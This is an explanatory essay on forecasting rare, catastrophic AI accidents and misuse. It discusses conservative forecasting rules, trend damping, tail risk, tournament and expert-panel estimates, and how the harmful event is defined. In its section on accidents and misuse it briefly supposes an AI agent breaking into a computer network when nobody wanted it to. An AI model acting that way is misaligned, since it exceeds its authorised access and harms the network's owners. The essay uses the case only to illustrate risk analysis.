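# Forecasting Improbable but Severe AI Accidents and Misuse When the Forecasting Rule Is Conservative

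## Conservative forecasting rules and rare, severe events

Forecasting improbable but severe AI accidents and misuse means estimating the probability of harms that have never happened, or never on that scale. Forecasters often borrow rules from other fields, such as sales, elections and population counts. Many of these rules are conservative. Forecasters who follow them stay close to the historical record, change their forecasts only on strong evidence, and distrust claims that this time is different. These rules have done well in tests, but an unprecedented catastrophe is by definition a departure from the record, and a forecaster who applies them without much thought can end up giving it a probability of zero.

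A forecasting rule specifies what a forecaster should do under a given condition. For example, one rule is to ignore a historical trend and forecast the latest value when the trend contradicts what experts know about its causes. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, counted 140 such rules, most of them drawn from studies that compared the accuracy of different methods, and likened them to an airliner's safety checklist. Under a conservative extrapolation rule, the forecaster projects the past record forward and departs from it only on strong evidence.

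### The Golden Rule of Forecasting

The best-documented rule in this family is "be conservative". Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) proposed it in *Golden rule of forecasting* as a unifying theory of forecasting. They call a forecast conservative if it is consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. The forecaster therefore has to find out what people already know about the problem and which methods have worked on similar problems. Armstrong and colleagues hold that the rule applies to every forecasting problem and matters most where the situation is uncertain and complex and bias is likely, which describes forecasts of AI harm rather well.

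From the definition they deduced a checklist of 28 guidelines, and then searched the literature for papers that had tested them.

| Part of the checklist | Guidelines | An example | Papers that found the conservative procedure better or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 6 | Break the problem into parts | 25 of 25 |
| Judgmental methods | 6 | Ask judges to write reasons against their forecast | 34 of 36 |
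| Extrapolation | 10 | Reduce the trend if the series is unstable | 16 of 17 |
| Causal methods | 4 | Use all important variables | 12 of 12 |
| Combining | 1 | Average forecasts from different methods | 15 of 15 |
| Adjusting | 1 | Avoid unstructured changes to a finished forecast | outside this count |

To forecast highway deaths under these guidelines, a forecaster splits them into miles driven, which tend to rise, and deaths per mile, which tend to fall as cars and roads improve, then extrapolates each and multiplies the results. For a conflict or a large project, five to 20 experts independently list similar past situations, rate how similar each one is, and report how it ended. The forecast is the most common outcome among their top-rated cases.

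The guideline on adjustments takes its effect size from an experiment by Goodwin, in which 48 people reviewed statistical sales forecasts. When they could make changes freely, they changed 85% of the forecasts. When they had to pick a reason from a list, they changed 35%, and their median error fell from 10% to 3.6%, which was still slightly worse than the unadjusted statistical forecasts. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Bad winter storm forecasts blame the managers* (2015) likewise blamed New York City's poor snowstorm forecast of that January on decision-makers, who intervened even though the city had forecasts from three validated models.

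Of the 105 papers, 102 supported the guidelines. In the 70 papers that allowed an estimate of effect size, following a single guideline cut forecast error by 31% on average (range 4% to 64%), which means that breaking one typically raised error by 44%. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence for seven of the guidelines, and five more rest on one comparison each.

The 31% is easy to misread. Only 17 of the 105 papers concern extrapolation, the part of the checklist closest to "stay near the past". Reducing an unstable trend cut error by 12%. Structured use of analogies cut it by 57%, and using all important variables by 45%. Much of the measured gain, then, comes from bringing more knowledge to the problem, and a forecaster cannot cite the average as evidence for predicting little change. There is also some reason to hold the exact figure loosely. Two guidelines share the top score of 64%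 and each owes it to a single paper, and the people who proposed the rule also ran the review and wrote a fair part of the literature in it. (They did check their summaries with the lead authors of the papers they relied on, and 84% of those they could reach replied.)

### From the narrow rule to the broad rule

Armstrong and colleagues began with the narrow rule that an uncertain forecaster should forecast little or no change, and turned to cumulative knowledge later. *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, a chapter of Armstrong's 2001 handbook *Principles of Forecasting*, has a version of the narrow rule. In uncertain or unstable situations, the forecaster reduces the changes in a time-series forecast. For cross-sectional data, which cover many cases instead of one series through time, the forecaster stays close to the base rate, the past frequency of a given kind of event per year,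 per use or per trial.

One of the chapter's conditions for this caution is that the forecast falls outside the range of the historical data, as any forecast of an unprecedented disaster does. The chapter also allows adjustments for expected events, such as a snowstorm or a planned price cut, if the forecaster can identify their timing and impact with reasonable accuracy. A forecaster who thinks some AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this decade can't identify its timing or its impact that accurately.

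The narrow rule had problems in much more ordinary cases. Armstrong and colleagues take economic knowledge to imply faster growth in a less-developed country that has made big cuts in its barriers to trade and investment and in its regulation of business. A forecaster who lowers the growth forecast to be safe contradicts that knowledge. Their other example is a seller of baked beans with a small market share who cuts the price by 20%. A forecast of unchanged sales looks cautious but ignores what economists have measured about how buyers respond to prices. Cases like the growth forecast led Armstrong and colleagues to the broad rule that a forecast should be consistent with all established knowledge, even where that implies a large change.

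The two rules give much the same forecast on most problems. They differ when the forecaster knows something that the record of past events does not yet show. If that record contains no AI disaster, the narrow rule supports a forecast of no disaster. Under the broad rule, the forecaster must consider what engineers and security researchers know about how the systems fail, how widely people use them and who might want to abuse them before making a forecast.

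A weakness of the broad rule is that anyone who expects upheaval can present a pet theory as established knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues want forecasters to demand evidence for claims that the world has changed, and they cite investors in bubbles from Dutch tulips to dot-com shares who believed that past experience no longer applied. That seems like a good habit, but it is unclear how much evidence is enough when forecasters give an event a small probability rather than predict that it will happen.

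### Damping and its relatives

The commonest way to act on the narrow rule is to damp a trend, that is, to project it forward at shrinking strength. Take an invented registry that received 100 reports of AI incidents this year, after a steady rise of 20 a year. A forecaster who extends the full trend adds 20 for every year ahead. A forecaster who damps it with a factor of 0.8 adds 20 × 0.8 = 16 in the first year, 16 × 0.8 = 12.8 in the second, and so on. In general, with current level *L*, trend *T* and damping factor φ, the forecast for *h* years ahead is

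*L* + *T* × (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*).

| Years ahead | Full trend (φ = 1) | Damped trend (φ = 0.8) | No change (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 116 | 100 |
| 2 | 140 | 129 | 100 |
| 3 | 160 | 139 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 154 | 100 |

However far ahead the forecaster looks, the damped forecast never passes 180, because the added terms shrink towards a total of 80.

In the review by Armstrong and colleagues, damping trends improved accuracy in seven of eight papers. *Why the damped trend works* cites later assessments that found damping hard to beat when a forecaster applies one method to a whole collection of series. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, prefers to set the amount of damping with a form of exponential smoothing, a statistical method that gives recent values more weight, and objects to the subjective judgment that the checklist requires.

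Damping a trend can also break the broad rule. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years, which had held for more than half a century when they wrote. They would not call a forecast of slower progress conservative without strong evidence that the trend's causes had changed.

The other common forms are simpler. The no-change forecast repeats the latest value. It does surprisingly well on series whose trend runs opposite to the direction their known causes imply. On 20 such annual series, dropping the trend cut the median error by 18% one year ahead and by 40% six years ahead. Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones, because the extremes were partly due to luck. If a hospital made 12 serious drug errors this year and similar hospitals average six, a sensible forecast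 for next year lies somewhere between the two. For a single new case with no series, the forecaster starts from the base rate among similar past cases, called the reference class, and moves away from it reluctantly. Green and colleagues recommend this for uncertain situations generally.

### What the tests measured

Nearly all of this evidence concerns point forecasts of ordinary quantities. A point forecast is a single predicted value, with no probabilities for other values. The papers behind the Golden Rule tested forecasts of camera and light-bulb sales, airline passengers, company earnings, county populations and votes for president. They mostly measured accuracy by the typical size of the error, often as a percentage of the true value. That percentage is undefined for a year without a catastrophe, because the true number of catastrophes is zero. A few studies covered something else,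 such as the decisions made in eight conflicts, or how sure people were of their answers to general-knowledge questions. The tested series most similar to disasters were airline accidents, car accidents and Chinese epidemics, all of which happen often enough to form a data series.

*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014), a working draft, states that it deals with point forecasts and does not address the assessment of uncertainty. *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2015), a reply to critics, still lists prediction intervals as a subject for research.

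### Tail events and expected loss

Forecasting rare harms requires a few terms that point forecasting doesn't need. We can explain them using made-up numbers for the water damage a house might suffer in a year.

| What happens in the year | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.900 | $0 | $0 |
| A small leak | 0.090 | $500 | $45 |
| A burst pipe | 0.009 | $10,000 | $90 |
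| A flood that ruins the house | 0.001 | $300,000 | $300 |

The flood is a tail event, meaning an outcome far from the usual range that has a small probability and, in the cases that matter here, causes severe harm. An exceedance probability is the probability that harm in a given period exceeds a stated amount. For this house, the probability of losing more than $5,000 in a year is 1%, which includes both the burst pipe and the flood, and the probability of losing more than $100,000 is 0.1%. The expected loss is each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes, which comes to $435 a year.

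The flood accounts for $300 of that $435, or 69%, although it happens in one year out of a thousand. This is typical of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but common enough to dominate the total or the average. Each event in the table after the leak is ten times less likely than the one before it but 20 or 30 times more costly, so probability times cost grows. By contrast, the tallest person in a crowd of a thousand adds almost nothing to the crowd's average height.

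The best single guess for next year's damage is still zero, and it will be right nine times out of ten. But a householder who relied on it to decide whether to buy insurance would make a serious mistake. *Forecasting and uncertainty* makes a similar point on a much larger scale. It opens with the tsunami of December 2004, which killed 230,000 people, and argues that forecasters should try to assess uncertainty realistically instead of trying to predict accurately.

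### Accidents and misuse

AI can cause harm through accidents or misuse, and the two need separate estimates. An accident is harm that no one intended, such as when a system that balances the load on a power grid misreads a fault and blacks out a region. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of AI, such as by having a model write the software for an attack on a hospital. The distinction depends on human intention, so an AI agent that breaks into a computer network when nobody wanted it to has caused an accident, even if its steps look deliberate.

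The risk of accidents depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails in use, and what could prevent a failure from causing serious harm. For misuse, a forecaster needs to know how many people want to do the harm, how many of them would need AI to do it, and what defenders do in the meantime. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, which a faulty grid controller does not do. A new safeguard may lead them to switch to a different model or target.

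No one has a table like the one for the house, with the last row filled in, for either kind. The householder couldn't fill in that row from experience either. The probability of 20 years without a flood is 98% if the yearly chance of a flood is one in a thousand and 82% if it is one in a hundred, but the expected loss from floods is ten times as large in the second case. What should a forecaster do when the record contains no catastrophe?

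## How conservative rules drop rare outcomes

Under the narrow rule, a forecaster can leave a catastrophe out of a forecast without deciding to. Suppose that 20 AI incidents each cost more than $10 million over the past five years, occurring at a steady four a year. They cost $50 million on average, and none cost more than $1 billion. An insurance underwriter wants a forecast for the next five years and is particularly worried about an incident that costs more than $100 billion, over 100 times any loss so far.

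### Where the $100 billion event disappears

Most forecasts are single numbers. The forecaster projects four incidents next year at a total cost of $200 million and, under the narrow rule, repeats that projection for each year after. Suppose the $100 billion event has a 1% chance of happening each year. The best single guess for next year still leaves it out and stays at about $200 million, but the expected loss from the event is 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion a year, five times the expected loss from all the ordinary incidents together. An underwriter who receives the $200 million figure can't tell whether the forecaster judged the large event unlikely or never thought about it.

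Even under the broad rule, a forecaster can consult every engineer and security researcher in the field and still lose what they said by recording only one number.

A forecaster who does report probabilities can still drop a rare event by dividing the number of past events by the number of years and using the result as the annual probability. Zero events in five years then becomes a probability of zero. But five years without an event doesn't show that the risk is close to zero. Suppose each incident had a 1 in 50 chance of growing into a $100 billion disaster. At four incidents a year, a disaster would happen every 12 or 13 years on average, yet the chance of seeing none in five years, or 20 incidents, would be 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Statisticians have ways to draw a usable estimate from a count of zero, but a forecaster who follows only the narrow rule has no reason to look for them.

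People also make this mistake without doing any arithmetic. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright attribute it to judging an event's probability by how easily it comes to mind. People may therefore default to a probability at or near zero for an event that has never happened or last happened long ago. Goodwin and Wright also describe forecasters who start from the current value and adjust too little for future conditions, which is roughly what the narrow rule recommends.

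Damping can shrink the estimate a great deal, though not to zero. The danger from AI depends on how many organisations use it for something important and on what it can do there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 companies now let an AI system run a critical service with no person approving its actions, that the number of companies doubles every year, and that each deployment has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a $100 billion loss. To damp the doubling with a factor of 0.8, the forecaster multiplies the number of companies by 2^0.8 = 1.74 in the first year, by 2^0.64 = 1.56 in the second, and so on.

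| Forecast of use | Deployments in year 5 | Sum of yearly deployments, years 1–5 | Chance of a $100 billion event in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full growth | 3,200 | 6,200 | 0.62% |
| Damped growth | 645 | 1,991 | 0.20% |
| No change | 100 | 500 | 0.05% |

The damped estimate is a third of the full-growth estimate, and the no-change estimate is about a twelfth. If the chance per deployment also doubled every year because the systems became more capable, a forecaster who damped both kinds of growth would put the risk in year five at 4% of the undamped figure. Some damping may well be right, since no doubling lasts forever. The right amount depends on what limits the growth, which the forecaster has to learn from facts about budgets, chips and customers.

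The forecaster may also throw out a scenario because nothing like it has happened. In the invented record, no scenario for a $100 billion loss has a precedent, so a forecaster who requires one rules them all out. How strict this test is depends heavily on how the scenario is worded. A forecaster who looks for an AI system that stopped payments at a dozen banks on the same day will find no match in the record, but she will find real cases if she looks for any faulty software that stopped work at many companies at once.

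Goodwin and Wright note that a narrower definition always leaves fewer past cases. For example, the yearly number of terrorist attacks worldwide is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a given week. Goodwin and Wright also worry about structured analogies, which did well in the review by Armstrong and colleagues. Close attention to similar past cases may distract forecasters from events outside the reference class, especially when the class contains few cases.

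### Judgement, statistics and rare events

Goodwin and Wright reviewed how well the main forecasting methods handle rare, high-impact events and found basic weaknesses in all of them. They were most concerned about events that forecasters implicitly give a probability of zero.

Statistical models can handle large amounts of data without the biases of human judgement. But most of the data lie near the middle of the range, and a model that fits the middle well can be badly wrong about the extremes. Financial models, for example, often assume that price changes follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. Goodwin and Wright cite Nassim Taleb's account of Black Monday, the 1987 stock-market crash, when prices fell by 20 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a fall that large should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.

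Experts do well in some fields and poorly in others. American weather forecasters are the classic success. They make forecasts constantly and soon learn whether they were right, and for some kinds of weather their probabilities were more accurate than the available statistical methods. A review by Bolger and Wright found that experts performed well in six studies and poorly in nine. Performance seemed to depend on whether the task was part of the experts' normal work and whether they got feedback they could learn from. Life-insurance underwriters did little better than lay people, even in an experiment that kept close to their daily work. An underwriter who accepts a bad risk may not find out for 20 years, when the customer dies.

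Forecasters may get no feedback at all on predictions of major nuclear accidents or a $100 billion loss caused by AI. An AI researcher can learn from experience how systems behave, and a superforecaster can learn to predict elections, but neither has had any practice forecasting such events.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a good record on elections, Oscars and box-office hits, which all have a short list of possible outcomes. Goodwin and Wright found less evidence on rare events, and point out that someone has to think of an event before anyone can write a contract on it. Scenario planning, in which managers write several plausible futures without giving them probabilities, is supposed to help people think of such events. But in a workshop they describe at a large European bank, only months before the American sub-prime mortgage crisis,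 the directors showed no awareness of anything that might lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering buying more sub-prime debt.

Good evidence also supports conservative rules. In one study that Goodwin and Wright cite, more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or better, while the survival rate of new businesses may be as low as 33%. People tend to see their own case as unique and ignore the base rate. Conservative rules correct this habit, and a forecaster who dropped them would probably forecast most things less accurately. But the $100 billion loss has no comparable base rate for a forecaster to use.

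### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

We can at least partly test whether caution has made AI forecasts less accurate. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) or experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasons to a team and then revised their forecasts. The institute gave prizes for good explanations.

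They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Both are far worse than a $100 billion loss. The medians for AI were as follows.

| AI causes … | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
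| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and between five and six times for 2100. The two groups were much closer on other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. It reports the widest gap on AI and the narrowest on nuclear war.

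Some of the reasoning behind the low numbers looks like a conservative rule. Hadshar lists the arguments that the teams recorded, including that past predictions of advanced AI had a poor record. Some members of one team argued that killing a tenth of humanity was very unlikely, given the base rate, because it would be so hard to organise. But forecasters who gave low numbers also argued, without relying on precedent, that people would defend themselves and that AI might improve security as well as weaken it.

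The tournament's spending forecasts give clearer evidence of damping. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' answers with the figures that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used in a model of AI progress. Both the superforecasters and the experts expected spending on AI training to grow far more slowly than Epoch did. Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4% a year, the superforecasters' was 6.4% to 11%, and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, and growth of 34% multiplies it by 4.3. The superforecasters also started from a lower level, $35 million compared with Epoch's $60 million. Epoch's figures are estimates too, so the comparison can't prove either group wrong.

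The experts are not a neutral standard for judging the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists regard AI as one of the gravest dangers. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. It seems quite possible that the experts who stayed were more worried about AI than experts generally.

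Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because they felt less at risk of embarrassment on questions about the far future. As evidence, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. This is a fair criticism of the experts who gave the highest numbers, but it doesn't show whether the low numbers were right.

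### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

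| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On these questions the more cautious group did worse, and it did worse every time.

Caution made forecasts about climate technology more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less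 accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of all participants' forecasts did much better than individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change method and no evidence that it beat the trend method.

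This is weaker evidence for the narrow rule than it first appears. The institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about improbable events, which didn't happen, and about things that change slowly. A forecaster who gives every improbable event a probability of zero will look excellent in any short test in which none of them happens. If the $100 billion event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the underwriter's forecaster could drop it and still have a 95% chance of getting through all five years without an apparent mistake.

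Earlier contests had shown much the same pattern on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. On tests such as MATH, the true scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions" for both superforecasters and AI experts. The superforecasters, whom the forecasting company Hypermind had recruited, missed by the widest margin. In the second year the machine-learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had the best-calibrated forecasts, so people could have done better with what was known at the time.

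A newer case concerns ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity is slightly short of beating the superforecasters, but the median expert had probably underestimated the pace by years. Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, so they are not the cautious group on every question about AI.

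### A bold forecast that ran ahead of events

People who expected very fast progress have made errors too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over all coding work and then reaching superintelligence, far beyond human ability, within the year 2027. The AI Futures Project included many specific predictions in the scenario so that it could check them later. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compared the scenario's first year with what happened and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

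Progress was slower than the scenario predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The value of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was also lower than predicted, but its yearly revenue rate was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as what AI agents would be able to do and how unreliable they would be, were on pace.

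The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the 65% depends on some of their choices. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the 65% because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which would otherwise count for too much. They also found an error in one forecast graph they had published with the scenario. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can handle was at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but 104% of the pace in the central path of the model behind it.

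At 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That is a fairly small error for such a bold scenario. The superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance were arguably further off, although it is hard to compare a scenario with a probability.

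A broader group of forecasters, surveyed on their predictions for 2025, erred in both directions. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88%, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Making all their forecasts more cautious, or all of them bolder, would not have fixed both errors.

### From capability to catastrophe

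These AI results all concern capability, money or computing power. Nobody has been able to grade a forecast of an AI catastrophe against a real one. A forecaster who was wrong about AI's mathematics scores might still be right about the risk of a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was related to their estimates of the risks by 2100. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives little reason to prefer the experts' 12% to the superforecasters' 2.13%, or the other way round.

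One other measure of skill did correlate with lower estimates. For questions about years after 2030, the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Among the fifth of AI experts who were best at this (only five people), the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 3% instead of 12%. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

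Capability forecasts affect risk forecasts somewhat. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. These figures cover only the people who answered this later survey, which used a slightly different definition of extinction. The superforecasters would probably have given higher risks if they had expected faster progress. But even when both groups made this assumption, the experts' median was six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

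Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a similar distinction about test scores. Two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about when AI will match human ability, because one of them thinks the tests are a worse measure of progress towards it. Similarly, a forecaster may expect AI to do very well on hacking tests and still think that defenders will prevent a catastrophe.

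More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. The superforecasters' median forecast was a 0.01% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by then, and the AI experts' was 0.35%. If no such catastrophe happens, which both groups think overwhelmingly likely, the outcome will be little evidence of which group's forecast was better.

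## Defining the event and asking a panel

The two groups in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2030 that differed by a factor of 35, but they were answering the same question. Public arguments about AI risk often lack a shared question. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a P(doom), or probability of doom, of 10% "not unreasonable". People who use the term often don't say what doom is or when it would come, so these two similar figures could describe very different futures.

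Before asking anyone, a forecaster who wants a usable answer has to decide how much harm counts, by what date it must occur, what it means for AI to have caused it, and what to assume about progress in AI.

### How much harm, and by when

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions about AI disasters of two sizes.

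The smaller disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The larger disaster was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' probabilities as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

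The same panel therefore puts the probability of an AI disaster by 2050 either above 50% or at 2%, depending on which disaster the question describes, and a headline could accurately report either number.

An event qualifies under the smaller question if it passes either 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses, and 50 deaths is a far lower bar. A faulty AI dispatcher that sent ambulances to the wrong addresses for a week might kill 50 people but cost an insurer very little. The underwriter who worries about a $100 billion loss therefore can't use the 62%, because she doesn't know how much of it comes from deadly events that cause small losses.

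Other thresholds in current use weigh deaths against money differently. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident by figures that also appear in some AI laws, as he explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of experts led partly from MIT, sets a threshold for catastrophe. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a set of forecasts by language models, has a series of thresholds, one of which appears below. Dividing the money by the deaths in each threshold gives a rough exchange rate between the two.

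| Source | Deaths | Or damage of | Damage treated as equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9, smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Casper and co-authors | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million |
| AIRO, one threshold | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Almost any event that meets the LEAP definition, at $2 billion a death, will do so through deaths, while most events that meet the definition in the last row, at $100,000 a death, will probably do so through financial damage. Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking about deaths and damage separately.

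The probability also depends on the deadline. The experts and superforecasters in Wave 9 estimated that an event of the smaller kind, if it happens by 2050, has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62% by these figures gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These results are approximate because the product of two medians need not be the median of actual forecasts. The underwriter is pricing five years of cover and so needs a figure like the 16% for 2031.

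### What counts as caused by AI

Wave 9 asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", while AIRO asks about those in which AI was the proximate cause, a legal term for the cause closest to the harm. Both phrases leave hard cases. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find a flaw in hospital software, writes the attack itself, and gets in because the hospital skipped an update. The gang, the model and the hospital all contributed. A forecaster who asks whether the attack would have happened without AI may say that AI caused it, while one who looks for the last decisive act will blame the gang.

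Cases like this are likely to be common. Forecasters in Wave 9 most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. People were attacking computer networks long before language models existed, so someone will have to judge how much of a future attack to attribute to AI.

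The larger question has the same problem. For a world of rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. Some respondents attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI because they thought it would become part of every path to disaster. Others thought the paths that don't involve AI were also large risks. These people could agree on what will happen and still give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because they would label the same pandemic or war differently.

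Defining a disaster by its financial damage can also be ambiguous. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares predictions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and in a discussion of it a reader asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose sudden popularity had an effect of about $1 trillion on the technology sector. Most of the questions had rules that excluded this as a disaster, but two did not, including one about whether an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of damage before 2070. The people who wrote those two questions probably meant more direct damage than the effect of investors changing their minds.

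Gradual losses are harder to classify. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. Even assuming slow AI progress, the median expert in Wave 9 expected losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses rise in a straight line between those years, their total from the start of 2026 passes $100 billion by the end of 2029. If AI helped with most of those crimes, a forecaster who adds up the losses would count a $100 billion harm, while one who looks for a single event of that size would not. Wave 9's question was about an event, but some of AIRO's questions are about cumulative harm.

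A panelist in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, raised a related objection. If generative AI puts 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each out of work for a year, the damage already exceeds $1 million (it comes to $10 million), even if everyone else is better off. A definition has to specify whether benefits elsewhere cancel a loss. For a catastrophe they usually shouldn't, but lost wages in a changing job market are not obviously the kind of harm the question is about.

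### What to assume about progress in AI

Wave 9 also included questions about the probability of the larger catastrophe in two futures. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The middle row of the table shows the experts' median estimates without either assumption.

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
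|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

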